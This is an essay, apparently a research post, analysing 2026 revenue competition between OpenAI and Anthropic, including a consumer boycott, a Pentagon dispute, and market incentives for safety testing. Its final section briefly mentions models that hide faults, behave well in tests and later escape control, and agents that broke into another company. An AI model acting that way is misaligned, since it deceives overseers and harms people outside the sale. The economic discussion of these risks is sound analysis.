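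The model doesn't account for customer loyalty. If some customers stay out of habit, part of a lead carries over from one round to the next even after the quality gap closes. Customers' response to quality also differs between markets. A programmer who tests two coding agents on the same task probably responds to quality much more strongly than someone who opens ChatGPT because it is already on their phone, so a lead in coding should grow or disappear faster than a lead in casual chat.

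### How outside capital changes a lead

Investors' money can shrink a lead, even when the feedback is strong. Suppose two developers have revenues of $20 billion and $10 billion, and each spends half on compute. They spend $10 billion and $5 billion, a ratio of 2:1. If investors give each of them another $20 billion for compute, the totals are $30 billion and $25 billion, a ratio of 1.2:1. With a feedback strength of 1.5, the next revenue ratio would be 1.31:1, compared with 2.83:1 without the investors' money.

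This works only if investors don't favour the leader. If they divide the same $40 billion in proportion to revenue, the developers get $26.7 billion and $13.3 billion, and the compute ratio is 2:1 again.

In 2024, outside capital offset much of OpenAI's revenue lead over Anthropic. OpenAI's run-rate revenue at the end of the year was about six times Anthropic's, but its cloud bill for the year was reportedly just under two and a half times as large, according to Epoch AI.

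Anthropic's lead in revenue did not give it a lead in spending in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue was about $7 billion lower that quarter, but it spent about $6.4 billion more, excluding share-based pay and similar items.

OpenAI may not be able to count on this for long, because investors now seem to value both OpenAI and Anthropic mainly by their revenue. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is 25 times its September run-rate of $50 billion, but about 18 times the $70 billion it would report under Anthropic's accounting method. Anthropic's valuation at its listing was also about 18 times its latest run-rate.

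Investors also pay for growth, which helps a smaller company that is catching up. In spring 2026, Asplund put Anthropic's revenue run-rate at about $30 billion and OpenAI's at about $35 billion when counted similarly. Yet buyers of existing shares valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion and OpenAI at about $880 billion.

### How the lead changed hands

OpenAI was far ahead in revenue when many companies began buying language models. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts Anthropic's revenue run-rate at $87 million in January 2024, when OpenAI's had already reached $1 billion.

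| Date | OpenAI run-rate | Anthropic run-rate | Leader and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | At least $1 billion | $0.09 billion | OpenAI, at least 11:1 |
| End of 2024 | About $6 billion | $1 billion | OpenAI, about 6:1 |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | OpenAI, 2.2:1 |
| July–August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | Anthropic, 1.6:1 |
| End of September 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion | Anthropic, 1.4:1 |

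OpenAI's figure for the end of 2024 is an estimate based on You and Bye's growth rates for the two companies combined. The July and August 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Ehsan (2026) calculated Anthropic's September figure in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

The different accounting methods matter most in the last row. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's September run-rate was close to $70 billion, which makes the two companies almost equal. But Anthropic did overtake OpenAI. Raising OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion by 40% to allow for the difference in accounting gives $9.4 billion, well below Anthropic's $11.6 billion.

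The model can't fully explain how OpenAI's lead changed, because a positive feedback strength can shrink a lead but never reverse it. On the reported figures, Anthropic led by 1.6:1 in the summer of 2026. With a strength of 1 and no other influences, OpenAI would still have led by 2.2:1, so Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's was about 3.6 times what the model gives. If the model did explain all of the earlier fall in OpenAI's lead, from at least 11:1 to 2.2:1 over two years, the feedback strength would be at most 0.57 per year.

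Coding agents probably account for most of the difference. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the second-quarter result to Claude Code's continued success and slower growth at ChatGPT. You and Bye think coding agents crossed a usefulness threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold.

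In both cases a new kind of product brought in spending that hadn't existed before. A leader's existing customers help it only to a limited extent in such a market, and a smaller company can win by choosing the right product early. Asplund notes that OpenAI was slower to pursue coding, and that its flat-fee consumer subscriptions gave it less room to earn more from each customer. In September 2025, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code.

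### Epoch AI's forecast of the crossover

Before Anthropic took the lead, Epoch AI projected when it would overtake OpenAI. It fitted a constant growth rate to each company's revenue run-rate, starting when that company first reported $1 billion. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. The two trends met in August 2026 at roughly $43 billion, with a 90% range for the date of February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would delay the crossover to December 2026.

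Anthropic's revenue run-rate passed OpenAI's in the spring, a few months before the forecast's central estimate but well within its range. The forecast for OpenAI was close. Growing 3.4-fold a year from $20 billion at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have reached about $41 billion by the end of July, and its actual run-rate in August was $40 billion. Anthropic, growing tenfold a year from $9 billion, would have reached about $34 billion, but it reached $65 billion.

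Epoch AI had called extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger. OpenAI and Anthropic also expected their growth to slow. According to press reports cited in the forecast, OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic was projecting fourfold growth or less. At those rates, Anthropic would not have caught up with OpenAI until the spring of 2027.

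The forecast underestimated Anthropic's revenue but was about right on OpenAI's. On these figures, OpenAI grew about as fast as before even as Anthropic overtook it, so much of Anthropic's extra revenue must have come from growth in the market. OpenAI might have grown even faster without a strong rival.

### The compute shortage of spring 2026

Popularity can also hurt a developer, although the model assumes that it helps. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was so popular that it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. Its product got worse, and some programmers went back to OpenAI.

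OpenAI had enough computing capacity for them. It had contracts for $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $138 billion from Amazon, and it had decided to close its video app Sora, which was costing $15 million a day. Asplund thinks such shortages have recurred often enough to explain why neither company has moved far ahead of the other.

The shortage seems to have slowed Anthropic's revenue growth less than programmers' complaints might imply. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion, more than OpenAI earned in the second quarter, while OpenAI's rose by about $1 billion. One reason may be that OpenAI includes Codex in ChatGPT subscriptions, so programmers who already subscribed could start using Codex without paying more. Others may have used Codex when they reached their limit on Claude and gone back to Claude the next day.

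A shortage still weakens the feedback while it lasts, because extra revenue can't immediately buy extra capacity. It also makes when a developer contracts for compute matter more than the size of its budget. After chip rental prices rose 30% in early 2026, a developer paying the new price would get 23% less compute than one with the same budget and a long contract at the old price.

### Anthropic's slower third quarter

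Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the second. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes Anthropic executives meeting major investors to ease concerns about the slowdown. Growth of 47% a quarter, if sustained, would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, but it didn't extend Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times OpenAI's in the second quarter and 1.70 times in the third.

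OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to almost 50% in the same period. Dina cites Bloomberg, which attributed the increase to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents. OpenAI could afford the price cuts partly because investors were covering its losses. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%.

Anthropic, meanwhile, had to pay for the capacity it had lacked in the spring. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The disadvantage may be temporary, because Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

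The slowdown may also have been brief. Anthropic's run-rate rose only about 9% in August and September together, then 14% in October alone, to $81 billion. Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so a single strong month has a large effect. As Ehsan notes, holidays can also change the figure, and August is a holiday month for many business customers. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

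Three months is much too short to test whether the feedback strength is about 1, although the nearly equal ratios in the two quarters may suggest it is. Anthropic could not have spent most of what it earned in the spring on chips, used them to produce a new model and attracted customers with it by September.

### Did better models come before the money?

In the clearest cases, a developer's revenue rose after it released a better model. Asplund dates Anthropic's strength among programmers to Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI's revenue was still many times Anthropic's. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and its revenue run-rate more than tripled in the following quarter. OpenAI released new models in July 2026 and told investors that its growth had picked up that quarter.

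Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the spring of 2026, but Mowshowitz thinks its models fell behind that summer. If higher revenue quickly led to better models, Anthropic's models should have been at their strongest then.

Revenue probably does improve models, but more slowly than better models attract customers. Customers can switch within days of a release, whereas a developer may wait a year or more for the compute it orders. Anthropic's record revenues in 2026 would therefore mainly affect models released in 2027 and later. There is good evidence so far that better models bring in revenue, but it covers too short a period to show how much revenue improves models, because investors paid for most of both companies' spending until 2026.

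Anthropic may also have benefited from using its own models, without needing revenue first. According to Asplund, Anthropic released products more slowly than OpenAI for most of 2025, then sped up by using its own coding tools. That would be a second feedback loop, in which a good coding model helps its developer build the next product.

### What pushes the market towards a few developers

OpenAI and Anthropic together have taken a growing share of AI start-up revenue, even though the lead has moved back and forth between them. In May 2026, *The Information* put the combined revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups at almost $80 billion a year, and the two companies took 89% of it, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026) reports that their share had risen by 4.5 percentage points in six months.

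The other 32 companies were growing too. The total had risen 112% in six months, which means the two leaders grew by about 120% and the rest by about 50%. By then the rest had combined revenue of about $9 billion a year, an average of about $275 million each.

The count overstates how concentrated the market is. It leaves out Google, whose Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August, according to Sacra. It also counts some money twice, since a start-up that builds on Claude pays part of its revenue to Anthropic. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning a little over $100 billion a year, or roughly half.

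The cost of training is one reason for the concentration. If developing a competitive model costs $10 billion, a company with $60 billion in revenue spends 17 cents of each dollar on it, and a company with $10 billion spends everything it earns. An average company among the other 32 would need 36 years of revenue to cover the cost. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that such economies of scale could concentrate the market over time, even though the leading developers now compete fiercely. They also worry about tipping, where one company's lead becomes self-reinforcing, and about developers combining with companies that supply their chips or sell their products.

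Chip scarcity has a similar effect, because the companies with the most revenue and the best access to capital can reserve chips years ahead. But fixed costs and chip scarcity mainly keep small companies out. They give one very large company little advantage over another, which may be why the market has become more concentrated without one company establishing a lasting lead.

### What spreads it out

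Falling prices reduce what a leader earns from being ahead. A developer that cuts its price by 20% needs 25% more use to earn the same revenue. Anthropic's price cuts took about 3% off its third-quarter revenue. Cheaper models also become good enough for more tasks. Once two models both sort a company's emails without mistakes, the company has no reason to pay extra for the better one, and *b* falls to almost zero for that work.

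Price cuts can also drive out weaker companies, since a developer with few customers has less revenue to cover the cost of training. Cutting prices helps a challenger mainly when its investors are willing to cover the losses, as OpenAI's were.

Imitation, through distillation and open-weight models, limits how long a lead in quality can last. In the model this weakens *a*, because some of the quality a leader gains from its compute soon reaches companies that didn't pay for that compute.

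Multi-homing makes it easier for a challenger to win customers, but it also raises *b*, since a small improvement can attract a lot of spending at once. If the same developer always had the better model, easy switching would make its lead grow faster. In practice, the best model has changed every few months and different models have been best at different tasks, so easy switching has mostly caused the lead to pass from one developer to another.

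AI that does research could change this more than anything else, because it would raise *a*. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling compute alone makes research only 37% faster. If AI systems did all the labour, a developer with twice the compute could also double its labour by running twice as many of them, and its research would go twice as fast. If this raised the feedback strength from 0.7 to 1.2, a 2:1 lead would grow to 2.30:1 instead of shrinking to 1.62:1. Faster research could also shorten each round.

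In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Rivals that could buy access to equally good models would share the benefit, so a leader would gain most from models it kept for its own researchers. Even then, it would need enough chips to run both the models and the researchers' experiments.

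## Can consumers change which developer leads?

Consumers could decide a very close race for first place in sales, but in 2026 the lead changed mainly because of what businesses bought. Early that year, many people said they would stop using ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's politics, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store. Even if everyone the organisers counted had cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost only 2.4% of its revenue, and its run-rate doubled over the next seven months.

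### How the boycott began

The QuitGPT campaign started in January 2026. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes a loose coalition of activists who objected to OpenAI's government contracts and its leaders' political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to a fund that supports President Trump. The actor Mark Ruffalo backed the campaign, which soon claimed 700,000 supporters on its website. But the organisers claimed only that tens of thousands had signed up to cancel subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*.

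It grew much faster after a dispute that didn't at first involve OpenAI. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and on February 26 Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

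Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which usually means that a firm has ties to a foreign adversary. Hours later, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network under a deal worth up to $200 million. Altman said the agreement contained the same limits Anthropic had asked for. Many users saw the deal as opportunistic because he had supported Anthropic's stand shortly before.

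Claude reached first place in the App Store on Saturday, February 28, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. It had already been climbing for a month, helped by its Super Bowl adverts.

### How many people left?

The best measurements come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% that Saturday compared with the day before. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, but if one user in a thousand deleted the app on Friday, about four in a thousand did on Saturday.

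Downloads fell 13% on the same day, but they had risen 14% on Friday, so the fall only took them back to Thursday's level. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. It was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Website visits fell further, by 17% on the week.

Claude's American downloads doubled in two days, and on March 2 they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. App Store rankings favour a newcomer in this situation, because people who already have ChatGPT don't need to download it again. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Installing Claude also doesn't mean giving up ChatGPT. One in five chatbot users had more than one app, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023, according to Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

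The boycott's organisers claimed 2.5 million participants by early March, far more than these data can confirm. According to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), that figure covered anyone who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, so it could include people who kept paying OpenAI.

### The most it could have cost OpenAI

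If all 2.5 million people had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million, or about 2.4% of its annualized revenue of about $25 billion at the time. The actual loss depends on how many of them had been paying and how many later came back.

| Share who had paid | Share of payers who stayed away | Subscriptions lost | Loss per year | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
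|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2,500,000 | $600 million | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 625,000 | $150 million | 0.6% |
| 20% | 50% | 250,000 | $60 million | 0.24% |
| 5% | 50% | 62,500 | $15 million | 0.06% |

Alberto estimates that about 50 million of OpenAI's 900 million weekly users, or between 5% and 6%, pay for a subscription. People who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions are probably more likely than average to have one, so the middle rows may be the most accurate. The top row could be too low if many boycotters had $200 plans, or if they persuaded friends to cancel and the organisers didn't count them.

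Alberto made a similar estimate, starting from the number of people who leave. If 10 million people left and one in twenty had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that would be 0.4% of the $30 billion he says it hoped to earn in 2026, which he calls "a rounding error".

OpenAI's run-rate rose from about $25 billion to $50 billion between the end of February and the end of September. At that average pace, it would have made up the full $600 million in five days.

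The effect on OpenAI's research would have been small too. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that was for research and the entire $600 million had come out of that half, research compute would have fallen by 2.4%, and progress would have been about 1% slower by Greenblatt's formula.

In March, Anthropic's revenue run-rate was nearly $20 billion. To bring it level with OpenAI, about 10.4 million people, a fifth of OpenAI's subscribers, would have had to switch from a $20 ChatGPT plan to a $20 Claude plan. By the end of September, the two companies' run-rates were about $71 billion and $70 billion by Anthropic's accounting method, and roughly 2 million people could have reversed the order by switching. But 1% more revenue buys hardly any more compute, so the new leader would have had almost no practical advantage.

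### The following nine months

| | ChatGPT's weekly users | OpenAI's run-rate | Anthropic's run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | 900 million | About $25 billion | Nearly $20 billion |
| Three months later | – | – | $47 billion (May) |
| Six months later | More than 1 billion | $40 billion | $65 billion (July) |
| Nine months later | 1.2 billion | $50 billion (September) | $81 billion (October) |

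OpenAI also had just over 100 million subscribers by November, about twice Alberto's figure for March, although the two counts may not cover the same plans.

The boycott could have slightly slowed OpenAI's revenue growth, which was 18% between the first and second quarters. In the extreme case where OpenAI lost all 2.5 million subscriptions to the boycott, keeping them would have raised growth to about 20%. That difference is far too small to explain why Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the same quarter.

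The boycotters also could not have accounted for much of Anthropic's growth. If all of them had bought Claude Pro and kept it, they would have paid Anthropic $300 million from April to September, about 1% of what it earned in those months. The publicity may have brought in other customers, including businesses, though no one has measured that effect. But Claude Code was already growing quickly before the dispute, and in June Axios credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

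ChatGPT was losing market share before the boycott began. Alberto reports that its share of the American chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while the shares of Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok rose. OpenAI's consumer business still grew because the whole market grew.

In June the campaign claimed four million "actions". According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, that total combined website signatures, shares on social media and "credible app usage data". The total is even less useful than the earlier count for estimating lost revenue, because one person could be counted several times.

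### What losing the Pentagon did to Anthropic

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer in the same week, and its sales still more than doubled in the next quarter. The contract was worth up to $200 million in total, a little more than Anthropic earned in an average day of the third quarter. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

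No American company had received the label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth had implied that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop dealing with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so a ban that broad could have cut Anthropic off from its main suppliers of compute and many customers, a much greater loss than the contract. But Anthropic told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter it received covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

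Some defence contractors dropped Claude anyway, Booth reported in March. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the dispute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that customers might also delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. Companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show that the losses happened.

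Anthropic's fast growth doesn't show that the label was harmless, because sales might have grown even faster without it. But Anthropic was short of chips that spring, so if a contractor cancelled, another customer was probably waiting for the capacity, and the lost order may have cost Anthropic very little. The same cancellation would do more harm to a developer with idle chips.

The legal position is unsettled. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's ban under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge wrote that the law wasn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the full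 court to rehear the case, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the court probably would.

### Whose money counts most?

By Sacra's figures, the 11,900 large customers that supply 74% of Anthropic's revenue paid an average of about $2.2 million each in the year to September 2026. On average, one large customer paid as much as 9,600 of the company's 40 million smaller customers combined.

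| Who leaves Anthropic | Revenue lost per year | Small customers who pay as much |
|---|---|---|
| One average small customer | $230 | 1 |
| One average large customer | $2.2 million | 9,600 |
| One of the five largest, at the third-quarter rate | $2.8 billion | 12 million |

Anthropic would lose about as much revenue if 260 large customers left as it would if 2.5 million small ones did. The large customers also need less coordination to leave together, since 260 purchasing departments may all react to a competitor's price cut or better model within a few weeks.

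Consumers have more collective influence at OpenAI than at Anthropic because they bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue. But that revenue is spread over 100 million subscribers, so each has about as little influence as one of Anthropic's small customers. A consumer boycott could therefore take more revenue from OpenAI, but it would need just as many people as at Anthropic to remove the same amount.

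The groups also overlap. Many people who pay $20 for themselves work for companies that pay much more, and what they learn at home can affect what their employers buy.

### What research on boycotts has found

Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, has studied boycotts in more detail than almost anyone. "The typical boycott doesn’t have much impact on sales revenue," he says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* People buy out of habit, and many who join a boycott were never customers. In one analysis King compared what people said with their purchase records. Those who believed they had boycotted a company bought as much from it as those who didn't support the boycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* (2019)

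Yet companies often give in. King examined 133 corporate boycotts held in the United States between 1990 and 2005, and about a quarter won some concession, the Kellogg School of Management reports. He thinks damage to the company's reputation explains this better than lost sales, and that press coverage predicts success better than the number of petition signatures.

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, tested the idea with share prices. The size of the group behind a boycott made no clear difference to how far the price initially fell. A single day's article also had little effect on average, but each earlier article about the boycott made the price change on the next day of coverage worse by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

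His best example is Disney, which a Latino media group boycotted in 1997 over its record of hiring Latino executives. Disney's sales stayed strong, but its share price fell 3.48% below the expected level as coverage continued. Disney then promised to promote eight Latinos to senior positions.

Every boycott in King's data had appeared in at least one major national newspaper. The many unreported boycotts presumably failed more often, so a success rate of a quarter is too optimistic for boycotts in general. The share-price results also can't apply directly to OpenAI, which isn't publicly traded.

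QuitGPT had several of the features that King found attract coverage. Its target was famous, a film star supported it, and protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3. In King's data, a celebrity's support almost quadrupled later coverage. But QuitGPT had no large, established organisation behind it, and boycotts run by such organisations got more than ten times as much coverage as those run by informal groups.

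OpenAI made a concession within days, before cancellations could have had much effect on its revenue. Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The timing fits King's view that bad publicity matters more than lost sales, although OpenAI kept the contract and may have had other reasons to change it.

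King mentions one recent boycott that clearly reduced sales. In 2019, customers of SoulCycle, a chain of exercise classes, stopped going after its parent company's chairman planned a fundraiser for Trump. King thinks the boycott worked because customers knew one another and would have been embarrassed to turn up. Nobody sees whether a person opens ChatGPT at home, so social pressure is probably much weaker there. It could be stronger in an office where colleagues choose their tools together.

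### Employers, staff and investors

A worker may have more influence through an employer than through a personal subscription. Suppose someone at a company with 1,000 staff has a 1% chance of persuading it to replace everyone's $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription with a rival's. The company spends $240,000 a year, so the expected shift is $2,400, ten times the $240 the worker could move by cancelling a personal plan at the same price. The largest employers can move more revenue. Sacra reports that the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. At $20 a month each, that would be $113 million a year, though Deloitte has surely negotiated its own price.

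King also says that a public scandal can make recruiting harder, and that authorities tend to be less lenient with companies that already have poor reputations. For a frontier developer, losing staff could easily cost more than losing subscribers. By the estimate in an earlier section, someone who makes the compute of a 100-person research team 10% more productive is worth about $26 million a year to Anthropic, which is as much as 108,000 subscribers pay for Claude Pro in a year.

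Investors react to news as well as to sales. According to BYU News, King and the sociologist Sarah Soule found that protests reduced a company's share price by 0.4% to 1% on average. They also found that press coverage made a difference but the number of protesters did not. OpenAI's plan to list in 2027 could make it more sensitive to investors' reactions to news. Even so, at the 25 times revenue its investors are paying, a permanent loss of $600 million in annual revenue would lower its value by about 1%.

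### Should one person stop paying?

A $20 subscription was about one hundred-millionth of OpenAI's revenue in March 2026, but a small share of a very large harm can still be serious. Suppose someone believes that a year of OpenAI's revenue adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people. That is 8 million expected deaths, or about 0.08 for each subscription's share. Even if investors and other customers replaced 99% of the revenue lost when subscribers cancel, there would be about one expected death for every 1,300 subscribers.

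The 0.1 points are invented. Someone who thinks OpenAI is a little safer than whoever would take its place, or that its models will lead to new medicines, could use the same method to conclude that people should subscribe. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the developer does more harm than good, and very little on the size of the payment.

Another objection to the calculation is that OpenAI won't cancel an order for chips because one customer leaves. Defenders of boycotts reply that it may cut spending once for every 100,000 customers it loses. Each person who leaves then has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the whole cut, so the average effect is the same as before. This reply is sound if lost sales eventually lead to cuts, but not if investors or cash reserves cover the loss every time, which is quite possible for a company that can raise tens of billions of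 dollars.

Some people would refuse to pay a developer even if refusing made no difference, because they don't want to be complicit in surveillance or autonomous weapons. Someone might likewise refuse to buy stolen goods that the thief could easily sell to another person. But almost every large company does something its customers object to, and no one can avoid them all. This is a weaker reason to keep paying when a good alternative costs the same, because the customer then gives up very little by refusing.

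The alternative also has to be better on the issue the consumer cares about. In its reply to Hegseth's announcement of the supply-chain label, Anthropic pointed out that it had supported the American military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. It objected to two uses. This gives consumers who share those objections a reason to prefer Claude, but not consumers who oppose all military use of AI.

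The product's usefulness is a reason not to boycott it. If ChatGPT saves a programmer an hour a week, and her time is worth $50 an hour, it is worth about $2,600 a year to her. She could keep using it and give some of that money to a group working on AI safety. A boycotter can answer that the programmer should compare ChatGPT with its nearest rival. If the rival is 95% as useful, switching costs her only $130 a year, and many people who plan to donate the difference never do.

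Free users probably hurt OpenAI slightly by leaving, except perhaps those who use the free version heavily and would never pay. Each departure saves OpenAI the cost of serving that user, about a dollar a year by an earlier rough estimate. But OpenAI also loses someone who sees adverts, supplies conversations for training, adds to the user numbers it shows investors and might later subscribe. If OpenAI's costs are like Anthropic's, a subscriber brings in roughly $200 a year after the cost of serving them, so even a one in 200 chance of subscribing is worth as much as the saving.

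The hardest objection for QuitGPT is that supporters who switched from ChatGPT to Claude left total spending on frontier AI the same, and Anthropic is also trying to build AI that improves itself. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues for refusing all generative AI until developers can make their systems reliable. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity but fears catastrophes such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure. He thinks none of the leading companies has a serious plan to prevent them.

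People who switch can reply that they want to change how developers behave, and that a company learns more from losing customers to a rival over a particular decision than from losing people who reject AI entirely. People who stop using AI also leave developers with customers who may not care about safety. These arguments justify switching only if the rival behaves better, rather than just having better publicity.

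Marcus expects the objection that an American boycott would let China take the lead, and his answer is to "make a deal with China". Consumers can't make such a deal, and Chinese developers would lose little if Americans cancelled ChatGPT. A boycott might help indirectly by showing politicians how many people want a deal, but a well-reported protest by people who never paid for ChatGPT could do that just as well.

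## Does market pressure make developers safer?

Customers push developers to fix visible faults that harm the customers themselves, such as wrong answers or leaked data. They put much less pressure on developers to prevent hidden faults or harm to other people, and competition for customers' money can lead developers to do too little about both. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company, but OpenAI's sales still grew by almost half in that quarter. Earlier that year Anthropic dropped a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, partly because it expected its rivals to carry on.

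### What buyers can see

How much customers reward safety depends on who gets hurt and whether the buyer can tell.

| Who gets hurt | Buyers can notice it | Buyers can seldom detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Wrong answers, leaked data, an agent that deletes files it should have left alone | A model that hides faults in its work |
| Other people | Fake intimate images, an agent that breaks into another company | A model that behaves well in tests and escapes control later |

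Ordinary competition works best in the top left corner. A lawyer whose software cites a court case that doesn't exist will complain or switch products, and companies such as Spellbook test for that kind of fault before they buy.

Buyers have a much harder time checking for hidden misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Suppose testing a model properly costs the developer $3 per subscription, and customers would pay $5 more for a tested model. If they can't tell which models are tested, and half are, they might pay an extra $2.50 for any model. A developer that skips the tests keeps the $2.50, while one that runs them loses 50 cents. Careful developers then have a reason to stop testing, even though the tests are worth more to customers than they cost.

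Harm that falls on people outside a sale is an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that creates intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear the harm, so neither the developer nor its customer has to account for it.

A developer may also invest too little in preventing faults that its customers do notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travelers bad legal advice. The agencies pay for any accidents and bargain with the developer over its fees.

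Suppose ten agencies each lose $1 million to the chatbot's mistakes, and the developer could halve those losses with $4 million of extra training. The training would save the agencies $5 million, but if the developer could collect only half of that through higher fees, it would lose $1.5 million on the training. The agencies can also train the chatbot on their own data. In Tsoy's model, they generally spend more on this than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants an edge over the others. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the victims wouldn't be customers and so couldn't bargain over fees.

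### Why two developers might both cut testing

Suppose developers A and B would each earn $10 billion from their next models if both tested them fully. If only one cuts testing, it can release its model earlier and take $3 billion of profit from the other. Each poorly tested model also risks a serious accident, at an expected cost of $2 billion to each developer and $10 billion to everyone else. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

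| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 10, B 10, others 0 | A 5, B 11, others −10 |
| A cuts testing | A 11, B 5, others −10 | A 6, B 6, others −20 |

Developers A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A earns $1 billion more by cutting its tests, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut their tests and earn $6 billion each, although both would have preferred to keep testing and earn $10 billion each.

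Each developer compares the $3 billion in business it would gain by cutting tests with the $2 billion its own untested model would cost it. It ignores the $2 billion cost to its rival and the $10 billion cost to everyone else. If customers were so wary of untested models that cutting tests won only $1 billion in business, both developers would test.

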